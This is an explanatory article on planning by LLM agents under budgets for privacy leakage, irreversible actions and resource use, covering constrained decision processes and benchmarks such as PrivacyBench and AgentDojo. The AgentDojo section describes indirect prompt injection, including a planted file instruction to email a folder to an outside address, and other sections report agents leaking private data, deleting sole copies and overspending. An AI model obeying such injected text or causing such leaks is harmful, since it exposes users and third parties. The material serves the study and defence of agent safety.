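# Planning by LLM agents under limits on privacy leakage, irreversible actions and resource use

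## Agents, task reward and cost limits

An LLM agent is a program that runs a large language model (LLM) in a loop. The model chooses an action, usually a call to a tool such as an email client or a file store, receives the result, and repeats until the task ends. Such agents send messages, change files and spend money, so an agent can finish its task and still do harm. The harms considered here are privacy leakage (information reaching people who should not have it), irreversible actions (changes that nobody can undo) and resource overuse (too much money, computing or time). One response is to score harm separately from the task, as a cost with a limit, and have the agent choose the most useful plan within that limit.

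The loop goes back to ReAct, a framework that alternates written reasoning with actions on an outside system. Designers have since added memory that keeps information across sessions, planning that splits a goal into steps the user never sees, and messages between several agents. According to the survey *Agents That Know Too Much* (2026), each addition increases the number of places where an agent reads, writes or transmits data. A user can read and discard a chatbot's mistaken text, but *Designing for Doubt* (Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) points out that an agent's mistake changes something outside the conversation and that later steps may build on it.

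### An office task

Suppose an office manager asks an agent to clear old customer files out of shared storage and send a contractor a summary of the work. The agent has a file tool, an email tool and a paid service that reads scanned documents. It lists the folders, opens the files, decides which are old, deletes them and sends the summary. A checker that tests only for what the manager requested marks the task complete, because the old files are gone and the summary is in the contractor's inbox.

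The run may still have gone badly in ways that don't lower the completion score. The summary may quote a customer's record, including a payment history that the contractor had no reason to see. One of the deleted files may have been the only copy of a contract still in force. Or the agent may have put every page of every scan through the paid service several times and left the office with a large bill.

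Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian cite ToolEmu, a 2024 test with 144 cases in which a language model imitated the tools. Even the safest agent failed 23.9% of the time, and the failures included financial loss, data deletion and privacy exposure, although no user in the test meant any harm. Newer models have since replaced the ones tested, but the way agents are scored is a more persistent problem. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian also report, citing Kapoor and colleagues, that graders of web agents give a score of zero to both an agent that abstains and one that leaks the user's credit card.

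### What the agent sees, does and causes

The terms used to describe such a run come from reinforcement learning (RL), in which a system learns by trial and error to maximise a reward.

| Term | Meaning | In the office task |
|---|---|---|
| State | The true condition of the world at one step | Every file and backup, the contractor's access rights, the money left |
| Observation | What the agent receives about the state | A folder listing, the text of one file |
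| Action | The agent's next move, usually a tool call | Delete a file, send an email |
| Policy | The rule that picks the next action from the history so far | The model with its prompt and surrounding software |
| Trajectory | The full sequence of actions and results in one run | Everything from the first listing to the last email |
| Task reward | A number for how well the agent did the requested task | High if the old files are gone and the summary has arrived |
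| Cost | A number for how much of one kind of harm an action or trajectory caused | Records leaked, only copies lost, money spent |
| Budget | The most cost that a trajectory, session or set of runs may incur | A ceiling on each of those |

Much of the difficulty arises because the agent cannot observe the full state of its environment. A folder listing shows a file's name and date but not whether another server holds a second copy, so the agent may not be able to tell whether deleting the file would be harmless or ruinous. *From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland and colleagues, 2025) therefore describes an LLM agent as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which the next state depends on the current state and the action, but the agent receives only observations. The agent therefore chooses its actions based on its history. In the notation of *Agentic Environment Engineering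 for Large Language Models* (2026), a policy π gives each possible action a probability π(a<sub>t</sub> | h<sub>t</sub>), where h<sub>t</sub> is everything the agent has seen and done up to step t.

In practice the agent may see only a bounded window of its history. *Retrospective Progress-Aware Self-Refinement for LLM Agent Training* (2026) includes the same restriction in its formal model. In a long clean-up, the manager's early remark that one client is in a lawsuit may have dropped out of the window by the time the agent opens that client's folder.

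Cost depends on the outcomes the agent brings about, regardless of the words it uses. Pandya and colleagues give the example of a shopping assistant that must keep the user's bank balance above the monthly cost of living. The assistant fails if the balance falls below that amount, and a filter that looks only for alarming phrases in its output would not measure this failure.

Leakage, irreversibility and resource use each require different evidence. To measure leakage, a designer needs to know who received which information, what they can infer from it and whether the setting allowed them to have it. Inference is central to the method in *PrivacyFlow* (2026). Measuring irreversibility requires comparing the state before and after an action and knowing whether any later action could restore what was lost. For resource use, a designer needs a limit and a way to measure use in the same units,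 such as the successful tool calls and output tokens (the word fragments that a model generates) in *Spend Less, Reason Better* (2026).

### The constrained decision problem

A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) puts reward, costs and budgets into one problem:

$$\max_{\pi}\; J_r(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_{c_i}(\pi)\le d_i,\qquad i=1,\dots,k$$

J<sub>r</sub>(π) is the expected task reward, the average total reward over many runs of the policy π. J<sub>c<sub>i</sub></sub>(π) is the expected total of cost i, and d<sub>i</sub> is the budget a person sets for it. For the office task's three costs, the solution is the policy with the highest average task reward among those that keep average leakage, average irreversible damage and average spending within their separate budgets. Leaked records, lost files and money keep their own units, so nobody has to decide how many dollars a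 leaked record is worth.

Many versions discount later steps, so a cost counts for less the later it occurs. This makes the mathematics easier, but a plain sum over the run fits the office task better. At a discount factor of 0.99 per step, a leak at step 50 would count only about 60% as much as the same leak at the start, even though the customer is no better off.

*Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models* (Chen, As and Krause, 2025) applies the formula to language models with several costs and budgets, but each action is the next token of a text, and there are no tools. *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (Pan, Tian and colleagues, 2026) covers agents that use tools. Its method scores every step for risk, using rules about tool names, arguments and personal data together with a language model's judgement, and subtracts each score from one shared budget. A risky step early in the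 run therefore leaves less for later steps. Because the budget is shared, a total within the limit does not show whether the agent used it on leaks or on something else. No published study yet appears to give one LLM planner a separate limit for each of the three costs.

### Why cost stays apart from reward

A budget makes any policy that exceeds it inadmissible, however well the policy does the task. An alternative is to maximize a single score, R − λC, where R is task reward, C is cost and λ is a fixed penalty weight. Under that score, an agent gains by causing one more unit of harm whenever doing so brings in more than λ units of reward. If the task is valuable enough, the highest-scoring policy can cause any amount of harm.

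Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, add that a designer usually knows what level of safety is acceptable but cannot work out in advance which λ will produce it. A penalty that is too small gives unsafe behaviour, and one that is too large may prevent the agent from learning anything. Finding the right weight can take a lot of trial and error. In an example from Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien's *Position* (2025), a search for the weight that would make half of a neural network's parameters zero took seven training runs.

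Sometimes no penalty weight works. Ramirez and colleagues give the example of minimising cos x for x between 0 and π/2 while keeping sin x at or below a limit. With a limit of 0.5, the answer is x = π/6, exactly at the limit. Replacing the limit with a penalty means minimising cos x + c sin x instead. Every c below 1 then gives x = π/2, where sin x is 1 and breaks the limit. Every c above 1 gives x = 0, which leaves the whole allowance unused. Similarly, an office agent would either ignore the scanning bill or refuse to scan anything. In convex problems (roughly, those whose trade-off curve has no dents), a correct weight does exist, but the designer still has to find it.

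The last argument for budgets over penalty weights is accountability, which may be the most important one for organisations that deploy agents. If someone raises a budget from one leaked record to five, others can see the change and question it. Lowering a penalty weight also relaxes the requirement, but it can be mistaken for routine tuning.

*ROSARL* (2023) proposes keeping a single reward, with no separate channel for cost, and choosing a suitable penalty for unsafe states. The penalty depends roughly on how much control the agent has over its environment and how long it takes to get around, and the agent can estimate it while learning. In experiments, the agents solved their tasks and avoided unsafe states where earlier methods often violated the constraints. This qualifies the claim that reward can outweigh any harm, because a large enough penalty can exceed a reward that has a ceiling.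 But the method suits states that the agent should never enter, whereas the office wants the agent to spend some money. Ramirez and colleagues themselves accept that a penalty may be the better tool for a soft preference.

A more basic objection is that somebody must still define leakage or damage even when costs are separate from the reward, and an error in the definition can make the agent unsafe. Ray and colleagues concede this but argue that separating "do"s from "don't"s still helps, because the prohibitions carry over between tasks. A cost for sending customer records to outsiders applies to both clearing files and booking travel, whereas the reward for one of those jobs is of little use for the other. This argument seems right for privacy and money, but it is less clear for deletion, which is part of what the manager asked for in the office task.

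### Limits on the average and limits on every run

The CMDP constraint keeps the expected total cost of a run, C, within a budget d, so E[C] ≤ d. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) compares this with a stricter requirement, that the total cost of a run stay within the budget with probability 1, or P(C ≤ d) = 1.

A toy problem in *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) shows how limiting damage in every run differs from limiting average damage. Each move left earns one unit of reward and does one unit of damage, and moving right ends the run. If no run may exceed five units of damage, the best policy goes left exactly five times and then right. If only the average is limited to five, the policy goes left with probability 5/6 at each step. From that probability, it follows that damage still averages five units,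 but one run in six does none and about 13% of runs do more than ten.

An average limit still gives some protection. Because costs are never negative, if the average is within budget, at most one run in ten can have a cost of ten times the budget or more. A large office might tolerate that for scanning fees but not for customer records. Pan and colleagues similarly point out that if nearly all of an agent's runs are harmless but a small fraction ε have a very large cost, the average is about ε times that cost, which can look reassuringly low. Chance constraints and conditional value at risk (CVaR) lie between the two limits. Chance constraints cap the probability of a bad event, and CVaR averages the cost over only the worst runs.

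Spending is well suited to a limit that must hold on every run. In *Budget-Constrained Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), each task has a hard budget and every tool call has a price, so software that knows the price beforehand can refuse a call that the agent cannot afford. Leaks and deletions rarely have a set price. The agent has to estimate their cost from what it can see, so a guarantee for every run is only as good as that estimate. Setting the budget to zero does not solve this problem. If costs are never negative, an average cost of zero requires zero cost on every run, so the average and every-run limits are the same. But if every useful action carries some small chance of harm, the only policy that meets this limit may be to do nothing.

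### Where the approach comes from

Control engineers have long built safety filters, which replace a controller's proposed actions when they would lead to a collision or other failure, and Pandya and colleagues adapt these filters to LLM agents. Early RL researchers instead changed the objective. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) traces worst-case guarantees to Heger in 1994 and limits on the probability of failure to Geibel and Wysotzki in 2005. The standard reference for the CMDP is a 1999 work by Altman. Ray, Achiam and Amodei proposed the CMDP as the common formalism for safe exploration alongside OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), a set of simulated control tasks with separate reward and cost functions.

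In their survey of agent safety, *Towards trustworthy agentic AI*, Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) divide an agent's work into perceiving, planning, acting, reflecting and learning. Under planning they list constrained optimisation, CVaR and "risk budgeting", meaning explicit limits on tool calls, cost or exposure. They warn that such methods usually give up some autonomy and performance for predictability. They cover privacy in the other half of the survey, with system security, where the usual tools are access rules, encryption and monitoring. That division may help explain why studies so rarely consider leakage and cost budgets together.

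### Prompt injection and AgentDojo

Some harm comes from prompt injection, in which an outside attacker puts text where the agent will read it, to redirect the agent from the user's task. For example, one of the old customer files might contain an instruction to email the whole folder to an outside address. The attack works because an LLM receives both instructions and data as text and has no formal way to tell them apart. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) calls a prompt injection direct when the user's own input overrides the system's instructions, and indirect when the text arrives in third-party material such as a file, an email or a web page.

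AgentDojo, by Debenedetti and colleagues, is a benchmark for indirect prompt injection. It simulates four settings (an office workspace, the messaging service Slack, a travel agency and a bank) with 74 tools in total. There are 97 user tasks, such as paying a bill, and 27 injection tasks, such as sending the attacker as much money as possible. Pairing each user task with each injection task in the same setting gives 629 security cases. Ordinary code determines the outcome by checking the simulated mailboxes and accounts. Debenedetti and colleagues did not use a language model as judge because an injection that fools the agent might also fool the judge.

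The 2024 tests used three measures. Benign utility is the share of user tasks that the agent solves with no attack present. Utility under attack is the share of security cases in which it solves the user's task without adversarial side effects. The targeted attack success rate is the share of security cases in which the attacker achieves their goal. A low attack success rate can reflect a model's limited ability rather than its safety. Weak models often failed at the attacker's task even after they began following the injected instructions, and more capable models tended to be easier to attack.

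The benchmark has grown, and *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) reports over 900 task combinations, so results from different years may not cover the same cases. Researchers also pair it with newer tests, such as AgentDyn, which *StepGuard* (2026) uses. AgentDyn has longer tasks and includes some third-party instructions that the agent should follow, so a defence that ignores every instruction in retrieved text would score lower on utility.

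In CMDP terms, the attack success rate is an average cost, where each attack has a cost of 1 if it succeeds and 0 otherwise. A successful attack that sends a generic email to a stranger therefore counts as much as one that leaks a security code.

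## Privacy leakage as a cost

Many privacy leaks happen without an attacker. In the office task, the contractor sees a customer's payment history only because the agent put too much in its summary. To penalize such leaks, a designer has to decide which flows of information are wrong and how heavily to weigh each one.

### Building the cost

Researchers usually judge flows by contextual integrity, Helen Nissenbaum's 2004 theory of privacy, which holds that a flow of information violates privacy when it departs from the norms of the setting in which someone first shared the information. Each flow has five parts: a sender, a recipient, a data subject (the person the information is about), an information type and a transmission principle (the terms on which the information may pass). In the office task, the sender is the agent, acting for the office, the recipient is the contractor, the subject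 is the customer, the type is payment history, and the transmission principle is that the customer supplied it for billing. The same sentence would probably be unobjectionable if the recipient were the office's accountant, so a fixed label such as "confidential" on the file can't determine whether a flow violates privacy.

*PrivacyFlow* presents a defence and a benchmark, PrivacyBench, which turns these norms into lists. Each sensitive fact f has an allow-set A(f), the people in the scenario who may know it. In one scenario, Sandra arranges home care for her father. The night nurse may know about his early dementia, the financial adviser about the telephone scam that drained his savings, and a family friend about the lockbox code. The allow-set is empty for the fact that Sandra's sister has threatened to sue for power of attorney. The lists leave out some of the theory. They record that the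 nurse may know about the dementia, but not for what purpose, so the benchmark does not penalise a message that mentions it to her needlessly.

The simplest cost charges one unit whenever a fact reaches someone outside its allow-set:

$$C=\sum_{f}\;\sum_{r\notin A(f)}\mathbf{1}[\,r\text{ learns }f\,]$$

This count gives a lockbox code the same weight as the price of a houseplant. A designer can correct that by multiplying each term by a severity weight s<sub>f</sub>, but then has to choose the weights. The PrivacyFlow defence uses four tiers: public information, personal or internal information, confidential information such as health records and passwords, and sensitive information about third parties. *CAMP* (Panjwani, 2026) assigns numbers, including 1.00 for a social security number, 0.90 for a date of birth, 0.85 for a medical condition, 0.60 for a salary and 0.30 for an employer. These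 numbers represent how easily a detail identifies someone, so a date of birth ranks above a medical condition, although many people would mind the medical leak more. A cost meant to track harm would need different weights.

Leakage also depends on how much detail a message gives. An insurer that only needs to confirm a ZIP code may receive the full street address, and a courier who needs handling instructions may hear that a parcel is under a "forensic hold". A factor between 0 and 1 for the share of the fact disclosed would lower the penalty for a vaguer message. Vaguer wording doesn't always protect privacy, though, because replacing a diagnosis with "medical issue" still reveals that there is a medical issue, which may be the fact that needed protecting.

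### Why a message has no fixed price

A recipient can also infer facts that a message never states. In a pilot study for PrivacyBench, an agent sent a manager an agenda that mentioned procedure deviations and remediation actions. The manager was under a confidential audit, which the agenda revealed. Similarly, a hospital that can look up a debtor's clinical records learns more from the words "medical hardship" than most creditors would.

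To cover such cases, the cost has to depend on what each recipient knows before and after the message. Let K<sub>r</sub>(f | h) be a number from 0 to 1 for how closely recipient r can pin down fact f after history h. The cost of a message m is then

$$c(m\mid h)=\sum_{f}s_f\sum_{r\notin A(f)}\big[K_r(f\mid h,m)-K_r(f\mid h)\big]$$

This formula assigns zero cost to telling people what they already know. Splitting a secret over five emails does not lower the total cost, because the costs of the five emails add up to the total rise in the recipient's knowledge. When the formula is used in a constrained Markov decision process, the state has to include what every recipient has already learned, since otherwise the same action in the same state could have two different costs.

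Nobody can observe K, so working systems approximate it. Panjwani's CAMP is a layer of software that protects a user from the company hosting the model, which receives the whole conversation again at every turn. It keeps a register of the types of personal detail seen so far and computes

$$\text{score}=\sum_{v}w(v)\,(1+\alpha\cdot\deg(v))$$

where w(v) is the weight of type v, deg(v) is the number of other types that have appeared in the same session, and α is a constant between 0 and 1. Suppose α is 0.2 and a bank customer mentions a name, then a city, an employer and an income. The score goes from 0.60 to 1.32, 1.96 and 3.20. The income adds 1.24 as the fourth detail but would have added only 0.60 as the first.

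When the score reaches a threshold, CAMP replaces the real details throughout the history with invented ones and restores the real ones in the reply. With a threshold of 2.0, one of three that Panjwani tried, this happens when the customer mentions the income. By then the hosting company has received the name, city and employer, and rewriting the history can't take them back. The score also counts only the types of detail disclosed, so once one customer's name and salary have appeared, a hundred more names and salaries add nothing. That would make it a poor measure for an office with many customer files. Panjwani tested the method on four invented conversations, which support the general idea better than they support the particular weights.

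Agents can also leak information over several actions. In the PrivacyBench pilot, they read a sensitive item during one task and later used it to add detail to an unrelated message. Checking each action separately can miss this, because reading, copying and sending may each look harmless. The timing of a calendar change can also reveal the contents of a confidential email that prompted it, although PrivacyBench doesn't test for that.

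### How often agents leak

PrivacyBench contains 5,873 tasks in 986 sequences. In each sequence, a simulated user gives the agent four to eight tasks, minutes to several days apart. The agent works with mail, a calendar and private notes, and can post publicly on social media. New messages and events arrive between tasks. *PrivacyFlow* calls each task a step, but each step is far larger than a single action in the formal model, with Gemini 3.8 Flash making an average of 12.6 tool calls per step.

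Language models wrote the scenarios, and automated checks tested whether an agent could finish every task without a leak. Another pass made the tasks harder, for instance by placing a secret next to the detail the agent needs or inside an item it has to forward. The researchers generated 1,054 sequences and discarded 68 that still had problems. The agent never sees the allow-sets, and no item carries a label such as "confidential", so it has to work out from the social setting who may know what.

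Two language-model judges then examine what the agent sent or changed. One looks for facts that reached someone outside the allow-set, and the other gives a utility score between 0 and 1 for how well the agent did the task. The agent is not penalized for reading a secret or copying it into the user's private notes.

| Model, without a defence | Steps with no leak | Sequences with no leak, if steps were independent | Sequences with no leak, observed | Average utility |
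|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 89.5% | 51.6% | 52.9% | 0.970 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 88.2% | 47.3% | 51.6% | 0.846 |
| GPT-5.4 | 83.4% | 33.9% | 38.3% | 0.922 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83.4% | 33.9% | 37.8% | 0.964 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 69.5% | 11.4% | 14.6% | 0.902 |
| Kimi K2 | 68.1% | 10.1% | 13.0% | 0.892 |

The two leak rates differ mostly because a sequence has several steps, any of which can leak. The average sequence has 5.96 steps, and if each were independently clean with probability 0.895, a whole sequence would be clean with probability 0.895<sup>5.96</sup>, or about 52%. The observed figure for Gemini 3.8 Flash was 52.9%. The other five models did three to four points better than this calculation predicts. Variation in sequence length would explain part of that difference, and leaks clustering in the harder sequences would explain more.

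The step rate corresponds to a limit on average cost, and the sequence rate to a budget of zero on every run. An agent would need to keep about 99.1% of its steps clean to keep 95% of six-step sequences clean, and none of the six agents came close.

Between 85.6% and 92.3% of leaks, depending on the model, happened on steps where the agent met its utility target. Adding a sentence to the prompts of three models, asking them to preserve privacy within the context of the task, barely helped. The share of clean steps rose from 68.1% to 70.7% for Kimi K2, stayed level for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and fell from 89.5% to 86.3% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

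### Checking the plan before acting

The PrivacyFlow defence makes the agent plan what to disclose before it sends anything. In one scenario, a user wants to send a door code and care instructions to a plant-sitter, Cynthia. The code is in a note that also contains three protected facts. In the pilot, an unprotected agent given this task leaked the price of a plant and the user's medical situation.

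PrivacyFlow starts with a triage step that rates how sensitive the data is and checks whether any of it is about to move from one setting to another, such as a family matter into a public post. In this example, triage flags the risk of sending more of the note than Cynthia asked for. A planner then splits the material into small blocks, labels each with its subject, origin and original purpose, and lists what each recipient already knows. Its plan keeps only the door code and the care instructions.

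Next comes a simulation of inference. A model combines the blocks that Cynthia would receive with her existing knowledge and looks for anything sensitive that she could newly work out. Any such inference joins the plan as a further block. A flow check compares where each block came from with where it is going, including leaks through tool calls along the way. Finally, a judge weighs the remaining risk against the usefulness of the task and issues a verdict:

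| Remaining risk | Low utility | Medium utility | High utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Execute | Execute | Execute |
| Moderate | Block | Ask the user | Ask the user, or execute with constraints |
| High, about the user | Block | Block | Ask the user |
| High, about other people | Block | Block | Block |

The last row works as a hard limit, because no amount of utility justifies a high risk to a third party. The two rows above it trade risk against utility. Before blocking a plan, the judge can send it back with instructions to omit a block, make it less precise or mask a value. The matrix applies to one request at a time and sets no budget for the whole sequence.

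Leaking steps fell by 53–80% across the six models, and the share of clean sequences rose by 22–55 percentage points. In the table, a sequence passes if it has no detected leak and an average utility of at least 0.5.

| Model, with PrivacyFlow | Steps with no leak | Sequences with no leak | Average utility | Steps on which it asked the user | Sequences passed | Passed, counting approved questions as successes |
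|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 95.0% | 75.1% | 0.942 | 3.1% | 75.1% | 76.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96.6% | 81.7% | 0.759 | 20.6% | 74.9% | 83.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 95.1% | 75.3% | 0.766 | 89.4% | 69.9% | 98.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 93.4% | 68.8% | 0.909 | 25.3% | 67.8% | 79.9% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 94.0% | 69.8% | 0.716 | 63.4% | 62.4% | 90.3% |
| Kimi K2 | 90.7% | 58.8% | 0.780 | 73.2% | 55.8% | 88.0% |

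With the defence, utility fell by 0.028 for Gemini 3.8 Flash and by 0.186 for DeepSeek V3.2. The results also depend on how success is defined. When a sequence passed only if it had no leak and full utility on every step, GPT-5.4 passed 19.2% of sequences with the defence and 26.8% without it.

Much of the utility lost with PrivacyFlow brought no gain in privacy. In a step-by-step comparison using Gemini 3.8 Flash, PrivacyFlow repaired 382 leaks, introduced 57 and caused 240 new task failures. On 201 of those 240 steps, the agent leaked nothing with or without PrivacyFlow. The agent had usually acted but left out a necessary detail, used a wrong recipient or setting, or done only part of the job. Better handover from planner to executor might therefore recover some utility without bringing the leaks back.

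The defence also increases resource use. With Gemini 3.8 Flash, an average sequence used 2.9 times as many tokens (about 761,000 against 258,000) and took 3.9 times as long (about 26 minutes against 7). The defence was not optimised for efficiency, but an agent with limited compute might not be able to run the full analysis on every task.

### Asking the user

Gemini 3.8 Flash asked for permission on 3.1% of steps and GPT-5.4 on 89.4%. For the last column of the table, where GPT-5.4 reaches 98.2%, the researchers rescored the results, counting a step as both private and useful whenever the simulated user approved the agent's question. The simulated user, played by Gemini 3 Flash, readily accepted most proposals, so an agent that asks about nearly everything will score well under these rules whatever it proposes.

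Gemini 3.1 Pro had about 12 steps with a question for each additional sequence it passed, and GPT-5.4 had about 19, with the other models in between. A real user would have to answer a dozen or more questions for each additional pass, and might stop reading them.

### How far to trust the scores

Gemini 3 Flash served as both judges, and models from the same family wrote the scenarios. The researchers checked outputs by hand but acknowledge that biases may remain. Their re-examination suggests that the results depend a good deal on the judge. Of the 292 steps that Gemini 3.8 Flash failed with PrivacyFlow, a second automated review found 92 ambiguous because the user's request or the earlier context arguably permitted the disclosure. Counting those as clean would raise its share of clean sequences from 75.1% to 82.4%. On PrivacyLens, an older benchmark with 493 single-action cases, a closer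 look at 91 privacy failures confirmed only 47. Both reviews rechecked only failures, so they could only raise scores and could not find leaks the judges had missed.

PrivacyFlow also has no mechanism to enforce its plan. The executor receives the approved blocks as guidance but keeps its access to the mailbox and notes, so it can still send something else. This seldom mattered in the tests. Of 200 failures the researchers traced, 63% began in planning and annotation and 27% in triage, while only two failures began in execution alone. The most common error was the planner choosing more revealing content than the task needed. But the main tests contained no attacker. An email with hidden instructions would reach the executor too, and software that refuses to send unapproved blocks would protect against this better than a planner's advice.

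### Budgets that accumulate

An agent's owner may also want to limit what information reaches the planner, since the most capable models usually run on another company's computers. *PLANTWIN* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) keeps the real files on a local machine and sends the cloud planner only a description made of fixed labels. The description might identify "artifact 17" as a recent, restricted document containing tables and dates. The planner then requests operations such as a comparison or a security audit, and local software checks the requests and carries them out.

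Each label has a price. The type of file costs 0.5 units, its role (such as "authentication module") costs 2, each tag for its contents costs 1, and each link to another object costs 3. The total for object o after T turns is

$$B(o)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Delta_t(o)$$

where Δ<sub>t</sub>(o) is the price of the labels newly revealed at turn t. Repeating a label is free. The local software refuses any release that would take B(o) above the object's threshold.

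An experiment on re-identification shows why labels that are harmless individually need a joint limit. An adversary tried to match a description to the right file among 15 candidates. Random guessing succeeded 6.6% of the time. Knowing the file type raised the success rate to 33.5%, adding the role raised it to 78.6%, and the full set of labels raised it to 94.1%. With 30 candidates, an adversary with the full set still succeeded more than 88% of the time. These rates apply when no budget is in force.

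Yu and colleagues tested the system on 60 synthetic tasks, measuring how well the planner's approved operations matched the expected ones. With Kimi K2.5 as planner, the score was 0.808, compared with 0.843 when the planner saw all the raw files. No password, key or other listed secret reached the cloud, whereas software that blacked out recognisable personal data let 16.5% of them through. The system kept these secrets out mainly because its fixed vocabulary of labels cannot express a password. The budget contributed little to this result, but it limits what the planner can deduce from the labels.

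A tight privacy budget makes planning worse. In a separate test of thresholds, the quality score was 0.801 at the default and at three-quarters of it, but 0.639 at half and 0.513 at a quarter. When Yu and colleagues let leakage accumulate over a session of 58 tasks, average quality fell only from 0.773 to 0.767, but quality on coding tasks, which return to the same files repeatedly, fell from 0.753 to 0.520. The limit applies to each object separately, so a planner could learn a little about each of a thousand files without exceeding any budget, and together those details might describe the whole organisation.

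### Leaks that travel between agents

When several agents share a job, a disclosure can be appropriate when it is made and still lead to a leak. Wu, Delattre and Cao (2026), in *Judging Before Propagation*, give the example of an agent that sends details of a medical appointment to a scheduling service. The leak is cumulative if the details expose a clinical condition when combined with data the service already holds. It is transitive if the service passes the details to a notification agent that should not have them.

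Task-graph contextual integrity starts from a map of which agent will pass work to which, and keeps a record of what each agent has received. Before releasing an item, the method checks every transfer that could follow against the receiving agent's record. The strict mode blocks the release if any of those transfers would be improper. A looser mode releases the item to the agents that may have it and installs filters that remove it before it reaches the others.

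Wu and colleagues built 144 cases from 48 workflows in healthcare, finance, human resources and everyday life. Each case has four agents and 30 items in memory. An adversary controls one or two of the agents, and the task needs seven of the items. The table shows results for Claude Haiku 4.5 agents, with GPT-5.6 Luna as the privacy judge.

| Check | Unauthorised disclosures per case | Questions answered correctly |
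|---|---|---|
| None | 15.84 | 81.0% |
| At release from memory, using the recipient's history | 10.47 | 83.3% |
| At every transfer as it happens | 6.11 | 80.7% |
| Whole downstream path, looser mode | 1.49 | 80.0% |
| Whole downstream path, strict mode | 0.62 | 77.9% |

A perfect judge that checked every transfer should stop every forbidden one without looking ahead. The 6.11 disclosures that remained suggest that the judge misses some of them, and judging early gives an item fewer chances to get past it. The benefit also depends on how the judge affects accuracy. When Claude Haiku 4.5 did the judging itself, accuracy in the strict mode fell to 62.2%, from 81.0% with no protection. The method also assumes that the map stays fixed while the agents work, which rules out agents that change their plans halfway.

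### When one disclosure is already too many

A budget works much better for harm that builds up in small amounts than for a disclosure that does most of its damage at once, particularly since the agent can't take the information back. In CAMP's scoring, a social security number mentioned alone scores 1.00, and the lowest threshold Panjwani tried is 1.5, so the budget by itself would let the number through. CAMP therefore has a separate rule that blocks social security, card and bank account numbers whatever their score.

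Giving an enormous weight to a fact that must never leak protects it only if the limit applies to every run, since a limit on the average across runs would still allow an occasional leak.

An outright ban on disclosing a fact also requires software that can recognise the fact. Card numbers are easy to recognise by their standard format, but most of the leaks in the PrivacyBench pilot involved information that was sensitive only because of its context. In one PrivacyBench scenario, a credit union's records mention that a debtor is staying at a domestic-violence safehouse. A filter for personal data might not flag a message that reveals this. To block it, the agent has to account for who is asking and what they could do with the answer.

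## Irreversible actions as a cost

Nobody can take back a disclosure, but an agent can often reverse its other actions, at least in part. It can restore a file from a backup, cancel a booking or ask for a refund. To score irreversibility as a cost, a designer has to decide what counts as undoing an action and how much harm remains afterwards.

### What counts as undoing

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for restoring an earlier state exactly. A full record of that state must exist. The agent, or the person it acts for, must already have the authority to write it back without anyone else's help. And no outsider may have seen, received or acted on the changed state.

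An action can fail to meet any of these conditions. In the office task, the agent may delete a contract that nobody has copied. If the only backup belongs to another department, the office may well get the contract back, but only if someone in that department agrees to help. If the agent publishes a wrong price list and takes it down an hour later, the website looks the same as before, but customers may already have ordered at the wrong prices.

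When an agent can't restore the previous state exactly, it may still be able to compensate by taking a later action that offsets the effect. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) sorts actions into four groups by how well their effects can be undone. Some actions change nothing, such as reading a file. Reversible actions have an exact inverse, such as creating a file, which the agent can then delete. Compensable actions have no exact inverse but do have an acceptable remedy, such as cancelling a ticket for a fee. Irreversible actions, such as deleting unique data without a backup, have no practical remedy.

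The two schemes classify email differently. Zhai and colleagues treat a sent email as compensable, because the agent can send a correction, while Waghmare and Sufi classify any intended delivery of content to outsiders as irreversible. The better classification probably depends on what was wrong with the message. A correction can fix a mistaken meeting time, but it can't undo the disclosure of a customer's payment history to the contractor.

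Reversibility is also different from severity. If an agent pays the month's wages into the wrong account, the bank may return every cent, but the staff go unpaid in the meantime. A permanent entry in an access log may do no harm at all. A cost that measured only reversibility would get both cases wrong. One way to cover both is to charge for the best recovery available:

$$c(a\mid h)=\min_{q}\,\big[\,F(q)+L(a,q)\,\big]$$

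Here q is a recovery plan (possibly doing nothing), F(q) is the fees and effort it requires, and L(a, q) is the harm from action a that occurs before the recovery or remains after it. L is high for the wages payment even with a full refund. For the log entry, doing nothing has no cost, so c is zero.

### Counting the states an agent can still reach

RL researchers tried to measure irreversibility without listing every kind of damage in advance. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, subtract a penalty from the task reward when an action reduces the range of states that the agent can still bring about. The penalty is proportional to

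$$d(s_t;s'_t)=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s\in S}\max\big(R(s'_t;s)-R(s_t;s),\,0\big)$$

where s<sub>t</sub> is the current state, s'<sub>t</sub> is a baseline state for comparison and S is the set of all states. In the simplest version, R(x; y) is the highest probability with which the agent can ever get from state x to state y.

Suppose a shared drive holds two files, A and B, and the agent can delete files but not restore them. The drive has four possible states: both files, only A, only B, or neither. An agent that has deleted nothing can still reach all four. After deleting A it can reach only two, so the penalty, which is the fraction of states it can no longer reach, is 0.5. After deleting both it can reach only one, and the penalty is 0.75. A simpler measure, based only on whether the agent can return to the baseline, gives the maximum penalty of 1 in both cases, so an agent that had already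 deleted A would have no reason to keep B. If the agent could restore files from a backup, it could still reach every state after a deletion, and both measures would give zero.

One weakness of this penalty is that each deletion adds less than the one before. If the example had more files, deleting k of them would give a penalty of 1 − 2<sup>−k</sup>, so the tenth deletion would add less than 0.001. The formula also weighs all states equally, so deleting an empty draft counts as much as deleting a signed contract.

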